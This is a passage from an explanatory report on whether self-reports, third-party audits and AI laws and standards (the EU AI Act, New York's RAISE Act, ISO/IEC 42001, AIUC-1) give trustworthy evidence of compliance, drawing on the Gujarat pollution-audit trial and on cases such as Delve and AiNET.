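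Organisations can also get the scope wrong by accident. Peerless' *Common SPRS Score Mistakes*, a guide from a company that helps contractors comply, says many of them lack the expertise to decide which systems belong in the assessment and miss some, such as cloud services. MORSE admitted that for more than four years it had used an outside company to host its email without making sure the host met the required security standard. A scan of MORSE's own computers might not have revealed this.

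Software can't verify every requirement either. According to Peerless, at least 60 of the 110 requirements, worth 164 points, depend partly on written policies. A program could confirm that a policy document exists, and a language model could judge whether it is any good, but a person would still have to check whether staff follow it.

### Whether the threat of a lawsuit keeps reports honest

Defenders of self-reporting can accept all these cases and still argue for punishing false reports rather than requiring outside checks. PreVeil, which sells compliance software to contractors, proposes that smaller companies assess themselves, keep evidence that the government can audit, and face real consequences for false statements. This would be much cheaper than requiring outside assessments of every company.

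The United States already has a strong law for this purpose, the False Claims Act. A company that submits a false claim for government money, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, which gives employees a reason to report what an outside assessor might never find. MORSE's whistleblower received $851,000, and two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team shared $201,250.

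Whether the law deters a company that thinks only about money depends on its chance of being caught. Suppose a false score brings in R dollars that the company should not have received, and it pays back k times that amount if someone catches it. With a probability p of getting caught, its expected gain is

R − p × k × R

which is positive whenever p is less than 1 ÷ k. LOGZONE paid twice the $253,572 that the settlement counts as restitution, so k was 2. At that rate, a false score pays unless the chance of getting caught is above 50%. With the full triple damages, the chance would have to be above 33%.

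The real chance was probably far lower. DIBCAC had assessed about 300 companies over roughly three years, equal to about 1.5% of the 20,000 or so that had scores in the database. Whistleblowers raise the odds, but Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026) describes LOGZONE's settlement as the first publicly reported under the government's cyber-fraud initiative that fiscal year, more than eight months in.

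The formula leaves out legal fees, lost contracts and damage to a company's reputation, and most managers presumably don't lie whenever it would pay. The three disputed scores date from October 2021, when the government announced that initiative, or earlier, so they are a poor test of how well the threat works now. The rise in contractors' doubts about their scores could even mean that they have started to take accuracy more seriously.

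MORSE's conduct is harder to reconcile with the liability argument. The law already applied when the consultant reported a score of −142, and the company still didn't correct its score until after a subpoena. The law may also discourage companies from checking, because a company that commissions an honest assessment creates proof of what it knew and can no longer argue as easily that it made a mistake. The rule on reckless disregard is meant to stop companies from avoiding assessments for this reason, but a prosecutor still has to prove recklessness.

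Robert Metzger, a lawyer who has advised the department on cybersecurity, told README that the act is a poor tool for enforcing security standards, partly because whistleblowers have a financial motive. Lawsuits are also too slow to help a hospital that has to decide this month whether a vendor is telling the truth. LOGZONE settled four years and eight months after it reported its perfect score, and Georgia Tech's research corporation took about a month longer.

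The case for liability would be even weaker for the folder-tidying agent. The False Claims Act covers only government money, so a private hospital would normally have to rely on its contract or on ordinary fraud law. The firm may also have said nothing false. If it reports that Microsoft's tool gave it a Grade A, and the tool did, the statement is true even if the deletion rule was off. The hospital would be in a stronger position if the contract said the agent can't delete or overwrite patient records, because a single lost record would then prove the firm wrong.

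## Do independent assessors report more truthfully?

Companies usually choose and pay the outsiders who assess them. An assessor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, so an outside report may be no more truthful than the company's own. The best evidence comes from factories in India, where researchers changed how auditors got their work and then checked the auditors' figures.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

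In the Indian state of Gujarat, a 1996 court order made highly polluting plants submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

The rules for auditors were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An audit firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when an honest one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors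 presumably never took the readings.

The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly put 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
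| Who re-checked the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the re-checks |

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found 59% above it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously concentrated just under the limit, with 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% in the re-checks.

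The approximate figures for all pollutants together were:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false "compliant" readings by about 80%. If the re-checks were correct and auditors never reported a compliant reading as non-compliant, a "compliant" reading was true about 66% of the time under the old system and 92% under the new one. The evidential weight of a "compliant" reading rose from about 1.5 to about 7.

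In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that its readings were still 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in wastewater, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old-system group also make the average reduction look larger. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations.

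The way the regulator penalized violations probably explains this pattern. It rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding a limit, but it made such threats in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit. The plants that cleaned up were the ones likely to face these threats after an honest report.

### Why the parts are hard to separate

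The researchers introduced the changes together, and they had too few plants to test each one separately. Some of the changes would also make little sense alone. Auditors who were paid more could still invent the readings. With re-checks but no random assignment, auditors could still attract clients by being known for leniency.

A simple calculation shows how the parts support each other. Suppose a false pass is worth B dollars to an auditor, a re-check exposes it with probability q, and exposure costs the auditor L dollars. For an auditor who thinks only about money, a false pass is worthwhile when

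B > q × L

Random assignment and central payment reduce what an auditor gains from a false pass, re-checks raise the chance of exposure, and pay tied to accuracy raises what the auditor loses if exposed. If a false pass brings $5,000 of future business and re-checks expose one in ten false passes, the loss has to exceed $50,000 to deter the auditor. If the client can't offer future business and a false pass only saves $500 of work, a loss of just over $5,000 is enough at the same exposure rate.

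The trial provides weak evidence about the separate effects of accuracy pay and re-checks. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to its trend, when accuracy pay began. But every auditor in the new system started receiving accuracy pay at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors reported more accurately at old-system plants after a re-check of another of their clients in that system.

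Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other industries, and that over a longer period the re-checkers might start colluding with the auditors. Pollution is also easier to re-check than most claims about an AI agent, because a second team can repeat the measurement at the same chimney.

### The Delve affair

In software, a compliance company often acts as an intermediary between the assessed firm and its auditor. It collects the evidence, supplies template policies and may recommend an audit firm. Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, offered this service for SOC 2 and other frameworks, and promised clients they would complete the process in days.

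In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of Delve's clients accused the company of faking compliance. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleges that the company wrote auditors' conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence, and that audit firms then signed them. The allegations were based mainly on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of draft reports.

DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports. This is less damning than it sounds, because the sentence comes from the description of the client's system, for which the client, not the auditor, is responsible. According to Inc., Delve replied that some overlap is normal because compliance platforms commonly offer a fixed set of controls, and that its templates are "starting points only".

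The auditor's part of the report is more of a problem for Delve. The leak included 259 type 2 reports, which are supposed to describe the auditor's tests over a period. According to DeepDelver, all 259 gave identical reasons why four controls couldn't be tested. One reason was that the client had made no significant changes to its people or their roles. Even if each client independently had a 95% chance of making no such change, the chance that none of the 259 made one would be about 1 in 600,000.

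Another of the four controls was cyber insurance. The reports said it couldn't be tested because there had been no cyber incidents, but an auditor can check this by asking for the policy. Some drafts also contained the auditor's final conclusion while the client's description of its system was still blank.

One possible innocent explanation is that the conclusions were placeholders that the auditors replaced after doing their tests. DeepDelver compared some drafts with the final reports and found that the only difference in the text was the auditor's signature. The auditors' working papers would be better evidence because they should show who tested what, and when.

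DeepDelver alleged that more than 99% of Delve's recent clients used one of two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient, which operated mainly from India despite giving American addresses. The alleged price is more worrying than the location, since an auditor can do good work from India. DeepDelver reported a quote of less than $2,000 for a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 security certificate together, which, as in Gujarat, may be too little to pay for the testing.

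| Question | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the auditor's conclusions? | Delve, from a template | Independent auditors issue all final reports and opinions |
| Did the auditors test anything? | No, they signed what Delve gave them | Yes, licensed auditors tested the controls independently |
| Why do the reports share text? | A program generated them | Clients adopt standard controls and edit templates |

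Delve also acknowledges that it supplies a draft report for customers to edit, so the dispute is about what the draft contained and what the auditors did next. Delve said in a statement that Infinity Compliance reposted, "We have never signed an audit report." That is consistent with the main allegation, which is that Delve wrote the conclusions and others signed them.

The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that on 3 April Delve's founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and cherry-picked screenshots. It also reports that Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company. One founder described this as "parting ways". The removal doesn't establish that the allegations are true. These accounts date from spring 2026, and none reports a ruling by a court or regulator.

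If the allegations are right, the clients had little reason to complain. DeepDelver admits that their own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, and says that many buyers never looked at the report. Delve also allegedly told DeepDelver that it had never failed an audit. This may have reassured clients, but if an assessor passes everyone, a pass is not evidence of compliance.

### A certifier that allegedly never inspected anything

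The AiNET case raises the more basic question of whether the outside assessor exists. From 2012 to 2018, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) paid about $10.7 million to use AiNET's data centre in Maryland. According to GRC Report, the contract required the centre to meet at least Tier III of an industry standard. AiNET supplied letters stating that experts from a body called UpTime Council had inspected the centre and found that it met Tier IV, the highest level.

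The government alleges that UpTime Council was not an operating company and had never inspected the building. A 2024 indictment accused AiNET's chief executive, Deepak Jain, of creating the body and drafting its letters. The Justice Department said the SEC had problems with the centre's security, cooling and power, all of which the standard covered. According to court papers cited by Data Center Dynamics, someone kept SEC staff from seeing equipment that might have made them suspicious.

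The SEC's inspector general reports that prosecutors and the defendant reached a deferred prosecution agreement, filed in court in January 2026 (SEC OIG, 2026). It requires $1 million in restitution, a $500,000 penalty and 150 hours of community service. The agreement puts the prosecution on hold and is not a conviction. Peoples Gazette (2026) reports that in August, AiNET and Jain agreed to pay $1.8 million to resolve civil allegations under the False Claims Act.

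If the government is right, the letters were a self-assessment under another name. The SEC might have discovered this early by looking up the certifier, asking for the inspection records, and insisting on seeing the cooling and power equipment.

### Who checks the assessors

Buyers can't investigate every assessor, so they often rely on a body that authorises assessors. For the Defense Department's contractor certification programme, that body is the Cyber AB. It has to confirm, among other things, that each assessment firm has a certified assessor and a certified quality lead, who checks the assessors' work.

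The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) looked at 11 of the 48 firms that the Cyber AB had authorised by September 2023. It concluded that the department had not ensured that the authorisation process was implemented effectively.

- When a firm said that its assessor or quality lead was an employee, the Cyber AB asked for the person's work email address and accepted it if it matched the firm's usual format. A former employee's address might still work, and an address doesn't show what job the person does. This is much like the import check in Microsoft's toolkit.
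- For four firms, the Cyber AB had not verified that the quality lead was certified. Its chief executive said that it had not strictly enforced this rule because it didn't think quality leads needed technical skills.
- For two firms, it had no signed agreement or code of conduct on file, possibly because it lost them when it changed computer systems. Without these documents, the inspector general warned, it could not enforce the removal of a firm for breaking them.

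Each assessment firm must also pass the security assessment it will later give to contractors. The DoD Inspector General watched the government's own assessors, DIBCAC, examine three candidates and concluded that two should have failed. One of them had not set a time limit for disabling unused accounts. The lapse was small, but a candidate is supposed to fail if it misses any of the 110 requirements. The assessors excused the lapse because the firm had only two employees. DIBCAC's parent agency later accepted the criticism in that case but disputed the other.

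The 11 firms were not a random sample, and the audit examined how firms became authorised, not whether they later gave contractors false results. It therefore shows that authorisation was weak evidence of an assessor's competence, but not that the assessors were incompetent or dishonest. Officials said all the firms would need new authorisation before starting assessments under the programme's final rules. They declined to create a separate quality check, relying instead on the Cyber AB meeting an international standard for accreditation bodies, which it did not have to do until December 2026 at the earliest.

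### When an outside assessor adds information

These cases suggest five conditions, which overlap with the nine requirements for independent verification.

| Condition | What went wrong, or allegedly did | What helped, or might have |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor | Gujarat's plants could shop for a lenient auditor | Random assignment |
| Who pays | The plants paid too little to cover the measurements | A fixed fee from a central fund that covered the work |
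| Who re-checks | The Defense Department had no quality check on the authorisation of assessors | Surprise re-checks of one reading in five |
| What the assessor may see | SEC staff could not see some of the equipment | Direct inspection |
| What the assessor loses if wrong | Gujarat's auditors could lose their certification, but hardly anyone checked their work | Re-checks that affected their pay |

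The evidence for these conditions is uneven. A randomised trial in Gujarat supports selection, payment, re-checks and accuracy pay as a package. The trial didn't test better access, because auditors could take readings under both systems, so the case for it comes from AiNET and common sense.

A group of hospitals could copy much of the Gujarat system. They could choose a verifier for the folder-tidying agent at random from an approved list and pay it a fixed fee from a shared fund, which they might charge the vendors for. A second verifier could repeat one test in five, and the hospitals could hold back part of the first verifier's fee until the results matched.

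### Whether outside audits are any better than self-reports

The Gujarat trial suggests that audits may be no better than self-reporting when the client controls them, but it doesn't show this of independent audits in general. Under the old system, "compliant" readings had an evidential weight of only about 1.5, and a reader who trusted an outsider more than the plant could end up more misled than by an open self-assessment. The same audit firms gave far fewer false readings when the researchers changed who hired, paid and checked them.

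The AiNET and Delve cases support the sceptic less than they seem to. If the government is right about AiNET, no outside inspection took place. If DeepDelver is right about Delve, the reports contained the compliance company's own conclusions with an auditor's signature. If DeepDelver is wrong, the case doesn't show that audits failed.

The hospital sees only the signature and can't tell a real audit from a fake one, so fake audits reduce the value of real ones. Suppose a proper audit passes 98% of sound agents and 10% of unsound ones. A pass then has a weight of 9.8, meaning that sound agents are 9.8 times as likely to pass as unsound ones. If a fifth of all agents, sound and unsound alike, go to an assessor who passes everyone, the weight falls to 3.5. If only unsound agents look for such an assessor, and half of them find one, it falls to about 1.8, which is close to the figure for the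 old Gujarat system.

The hospital should therefore look into the assessor before relying on the conclusion. It can check the assessor's licence, contact the assessor using details it found itself, and ask how many clients failed and when the tests on this agent took place. Copied conclusions would be harder to spot because they look normal in a single report. DeepDelver could notice the pattern only because hundreds of reports had leaked. A regulator or professional body that collected reports could routinely compare them in the same way.

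A better objection is that regulators could re-check self-reports too. The Gujarat trial had no group of plants that measured their own pollution, so it can't show whether self-reports with surprise re-checks would have worked as well as the new audits. There is some reason to doubt it, because a firm usually gains more from a false pass than an assigned auditor does. If the hospital's contract is worth $200,000 in profit to the folder-tidying firm and re-checks expose one false report in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $2 million to deter a firm that thinks only about money. A firm with five employees probably couldn't pay that, so the threat would have little effect. At the same detection rate, an assigned auditor who would save only $500 of work by giving a false pass would be deterred by a loss of just over $5,000.

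## What AI laws and standards accept as proof today

As of December 2026, most AI laws accept a company's own report and set penalties for false reports. They require an outside assessor for only a few kinds of system. Several voluntary standards involve an outside assessor, but some of those assessors examine the company's procedures without ever running the AI system.

### The two routes in the EU AI Act

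The EU AI Act puts its heaviest requirements on high-risk systems. Before selling one, the provider must show, through a procedure called a conformity assessment, that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift.

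Under the EU AI Act's internal-control route, the provider assesses itself. *Annex VI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the Act, and verifies that the development process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark.

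The documentation must include dated and signed test reports, so it requires much more than a list of installed components. But the provider chooses most of the tests and thresholds, and nobody else has to read the results before the system goes on sale.

Under the other route, the provider applies to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out what this body does:

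- It examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, with full access to the training and test data where relevant.
- It may ask the provider for more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it has to run its own.
- It may inspect the trained model, including its parameters, but only after every other reasonable way of checking has failed.
- After issuing a certificate, it audits the provider periodically, may test the system again, and assesses any change that could affect compliance.

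These are strong powers, but the notified body's own tests are a fallback. If the provider's results look convincing, the notified body may accept them without running the system.

The route depends on the kind of system (European Commission, *Article 43*). The dates in the table come from the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which postponed these rules.

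| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | The provider may do it if it has fully applied harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Seven other listed areas, including hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

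The Act requires no outside assessment in seven of the eight listed areas. The Commission may later extend the notified-body route to those areas, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough assessors.

The Omnibus also clarifies that an AI component doesn't by itself require a manufacturer to use an outside assessor. If the law covering the product lets manufacturers that follow harmonised standards assess their own products, they can still do so, provided the standards also cover all the AI requirements.

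The folder-tidying agent probably isn't high-risk, since moving files is neither a listed use nor a medical purpose. In that case, the firm wouldn't need a conformity assessment, and a report that scored the agent 100% on the Act's high-risk requirements would be measuring it against requirements that don't apply. If the firm added a feature that ranked emergency patients by urgency, the agent would have a listed use, and the firm could do the conformity assessment itself. If the feature also made the agent a medical device with a high-risk classification, the firm would have to follow the medical device procedure, which often involves a notified body.

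A hospital can tell the routes apart by the CE mark. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark.

### Who checks Europe's assessors

National authorities approve and monitor notified bodies. The Omnibus adds a list of codes for the types of AI that each body may assess, including one for emerging technologies such as agentic AI. A hospital could therefore check whether the body that issued a certificate was approved to assess agents. To avoid a shortage of assessors, the Omnibus temporarily lets bodies that already assess products also assess the AI in them, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

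The provider usually chooses and pays the notified body, as Gujarat's plants did with their auditors. The provider must declare that it hasn't filed the same application with another body, so it can't try several at once, but it can still start with the one it expects to be most lenient.

The Omnibus changes this for some systems supervised by the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. If one of them needs an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body. The provider no longer chooses its assessor, which was also one of the changes in the Gujarat trial, but it still pays the assessor directly. The change will probably affect mainly biometric systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

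Under internal control, no outside assessor checks the system, so the safeguard is a later inspection. The Omnibus lets the AI Office enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and order access to its AI systems. National authorities have similar powers over the systems they supervise. The maximum fine for giving an authority or a notified body misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide yearly turnover. For breaking a provider's main duties, it is €15 million or 3%. The higher of the two figures applies in each case, except for smaller companies, where the lower one does.

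None of this has a track record yet, because the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027. Until then, a provider that advertises compliance with them is describing its preparation. Systems already on sale when the rules take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

### One finished standard and many drafts

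The Omnibus cites late standards as one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard turns a broad legal duty into detailed requirements. A company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the company meets the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

EN 18286 is the first such standard for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies that wrote it, describes it as requirements and guidance for a provider's quality management system. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard creates the presumption only after the Commission has reviewed whether it accurately reflects the law and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The standards bodies adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October,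 according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

EN 18286 is about the organisation. A company could follow it carefully and still sell an agent that overwrites files, because the presumption doesn't extend to the system's accuracy or security. The standards for those matters are unfinished:

- CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was a draft out for comment in May.
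- iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the publication date for the cybersecurity standard, but the draft went out for comment only in May 2026.
- Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published documents from the responsible committee and 35 in development.

Providers of biometric systems can assess them through internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards for the technical requirements. Those standards don't exist yet, so if the rules applied today, providers would need a notified body. Once the standards are ready, many providers will be able to do the assessment themselves.

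### External evaluators for general-purpose models

The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the folder-tidying agent. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The Act treats the most capable models as posing systemic risk and requires safety evaluations and protection against misuse and theft for them.

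Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter commits a company to write a safety framework, test each model and send the AI Office a report. Besides running its own tests, the company commits to having qualified independent evaluators test the model.

A company may skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to one already shown to be safe for the risk in question. The second is when it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

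The second exception is reasonable given the shortage of evaluators, but it rewards a company for setting strict qualifications and offering low pay. The company also chooses the evaluator. The AI Office can check both by demanding documents, evaluating the model itself or appointing independent experts to do so. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or supplying misleading information.

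The code still goes further than the American state laws because it makes outside testing the default. But it covers the model, not the products other companies build on it, such as the folder-tidying agent.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, regulate developers of the largest models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

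The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

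A developer can satisfy that last item by reporting that no outsider took part. The law also requires the framework to describe how the developer uses third parties, but it sets no minimum for their involvement.

New York's bill originally required large developers to hire third-party auditors and report to the attorney general every year, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. California's expert group had also recommended third-party audits, but neither state's final law requires them. New York also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* puts the limits in the original act at $10 million and $30 million.

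A developer breaks the New York law if it doesn't follow its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it. It has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and a smaller share for larger companies. Because developers decide what to promise and are penalised for breaking those promises, an ambitious framework exposes them to more risk than a modest one.

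Developers will have 72 hours to report incidents to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and will normally send it summaries every three months of the risks from their internal use of their models. Officials can compare these reports with the developers' published claims. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details without having an outsider confirm that the redactions are fair, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

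Employees might expose a false report, as they did at MORSE and Georgia Tech. California's law protects certain employees who report serious risks. MultiState notes that New York removed similar protections from its bill.

Neither law covers the folder-tidying firm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the New York act.

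Laws on independent verification organisations don't yet require companies to have their compliance independently verified. The schemes in California and Connecticut are voluntary, and the federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

### Checking claims after the fact

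The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate a company's safety claims without an AI-specific law because its founding statute bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The FTC reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC has announced no finding against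 either company.

An FTC investigation has some advantages over a commissioned audit. The company doesn't choose the investigators, set their scope or pay them, and they can compel it to produce internal records. But an investigation can take years, and the FTC looks at only a few companies, usually after a problem has become public, so the lack of an investigation isn't evidence that a company complies.

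Two earlier FTC cases involved claims similar to compliance scores. accessiBe sold an automated tool that it said could make any website comply with accessibility guidelines. The FTC alleged that the tool didn't do this, and in January 2025 it announced a $1 million settlement with the company. TRUSTe awarded privacy seals to websites and promised to recertify them every year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the yearly check more than 1,000 times, and the company agreed to pay $200,000.

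The FTC considers an ad's overall impression as well as its literal words, so the folder-tidying firm could truthfully advertise its Grade A and still deceive hospitals. Deception would be much easier to prove if the firm had advertised its agent as "fully compliant" and had no evidence beyond the grade.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows an employer to use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

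The auditor measures disparate impact by calculating impact ratios, dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and comply, though it might face a discrimination claim under other laws.

The auditor must not have helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer decides whether the city's rules cover its tool. They cover it only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override human judgement. An employer can decide that its recruiters have the final say and that it therefore needs no audit.

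For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers call the rest "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law, doesn't use such a tool, or has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. An employer that dislikes its audit results also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

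In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer protection department enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Staff on the city's information line misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls about the law.

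Candidates can hardly complain about a tool they don't know exists, so the low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance. Employers also have little reason to worry about the fines, which are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day of use can count as a separate violation.

This shows that an audit duty can fail before any audit takes place, if the company decides whether the duty applies and the regulator doesn't check. It is poor evidence against independent audits themselves, because most of the employers posted no audit to assess. The same failure could happen under the EU AI Act, where a provider may conclude that its system in a listed area poses no significant risk and so isn't high-risk. The provider must still document that conclusion and register the system. The Omnibus kept both duties but shortened the registration form.

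### ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 and AI Verify

Where the law requires no proof, as with the folder-tidying agent, a buyer may ask for a voluntary certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 is probably the best known. An outside certifier first reviews the company's documents, then checks that staff follow the procedures in them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Certifiers have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, since 2025, and national accreditation bodies can check them.

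The certifier examines the management system, so it might ask who approves changes to the deletion rule and read the records of past approvals. It doesn't have to test the rule by ordering the agent to delete a file. The company proposes what the certificate will cover and lists which of the standard's 38 reference controls it applies, with reasons for leaving any out. The hospital should therefore ask for that list and check that the certificate covers the team that makes the agent.

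Cilla Ugarte and colleagues considered ISO/IEC 42001 certification the strongest available sign of due diligence, but not the technical evidence that the AI Act demands. Certification also doesn't give a presumption of conformity with the Act, because the Commission hasn't recognised ISO/IEC 42001 as a harmonised standard.

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing what an agent does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Every year, an approved auditor examines the controls of the company seeking the certificate. At least once a quarter, testers attack its agent, for example by trying to make it leak data or misuse its tools. A party that pays for failures has a reason to want demanding tests. But the start-up also gains if many companies adopt its standard, and those companies pay for their own certification.

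*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* matches leaks of personal data exactly with AIUC-1's control A.6 and links them to six other frameworks, including the EU AI Act. These seven links don't depend on how a system performs. The early GPT-4 model that got an E for such leaks would have had the same links if it had leaked nothing. The mapping shows which rules a test result is relevant to, but the result has to come from running the system.

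AI Verify, which Singapore's government released in 2022, covers both processes and behaviour, but companies normally use it to assess themselves. A company answers questions about its procedures and tests its own model for properties such as fairness and robustness, and the software produces a report. A companion tool, Moonshot, tests language models. AI Verify sets no ethical standards and doesn't guarantee that a system is safe. In 2025 the foundation behind it moved closer to outside verification by running a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms.

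None of the three schemes has its own legal penalty for a false report. A company that makes one could lose its certificate, and a customer or regulator could act against it under contract, fraud or consumer law.

### Where a coverage score fits

None of these regimes treats a tool-generated coverage score as sufficient proof of compliance. Even FedRAMP 20x, which relies heavily on automated evidence, requires an independent assessment above its entry level. The risk that a score will serve as proof in practice is greatest under the AI Act's internal control procedure, because a careless provider could rely on one and might not be caught until an inspection.

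A score is most useful there for finding gaps in the paperwork. *Lightweight AI Governance (LAIG) Framework for SMEs* (Młodawski and Wolniak) describes a system that keeps the Act's technical documentation in seven files beside the program's code. Whenever a developer changes something, software checks that every item on the Act's list is complete or marked "not applicable" with a one-sentence reason. It also checks that a person has resolved every doubt flagged by the language model that drafted the text. If either check fails, the software blocks the release.

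This could save small companies money. The paper cites a Commission estimate of €216,000 to €319,000 in first-year compliance costs for one AI system at a company with 50 employees. But its only example is an invented company, and it doesn't measure time or cost. Młodawski and Wolniak present the result as preparation for a conformity assessment, not a replacement for one, and warn that teams may treat the checklists as a formality. An author can also get full coverage by marking difficult items "not applicable", so a reviewer should first read the reasons given for those items.

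The legitimate use of a score under the other regimes is similar but narrower:

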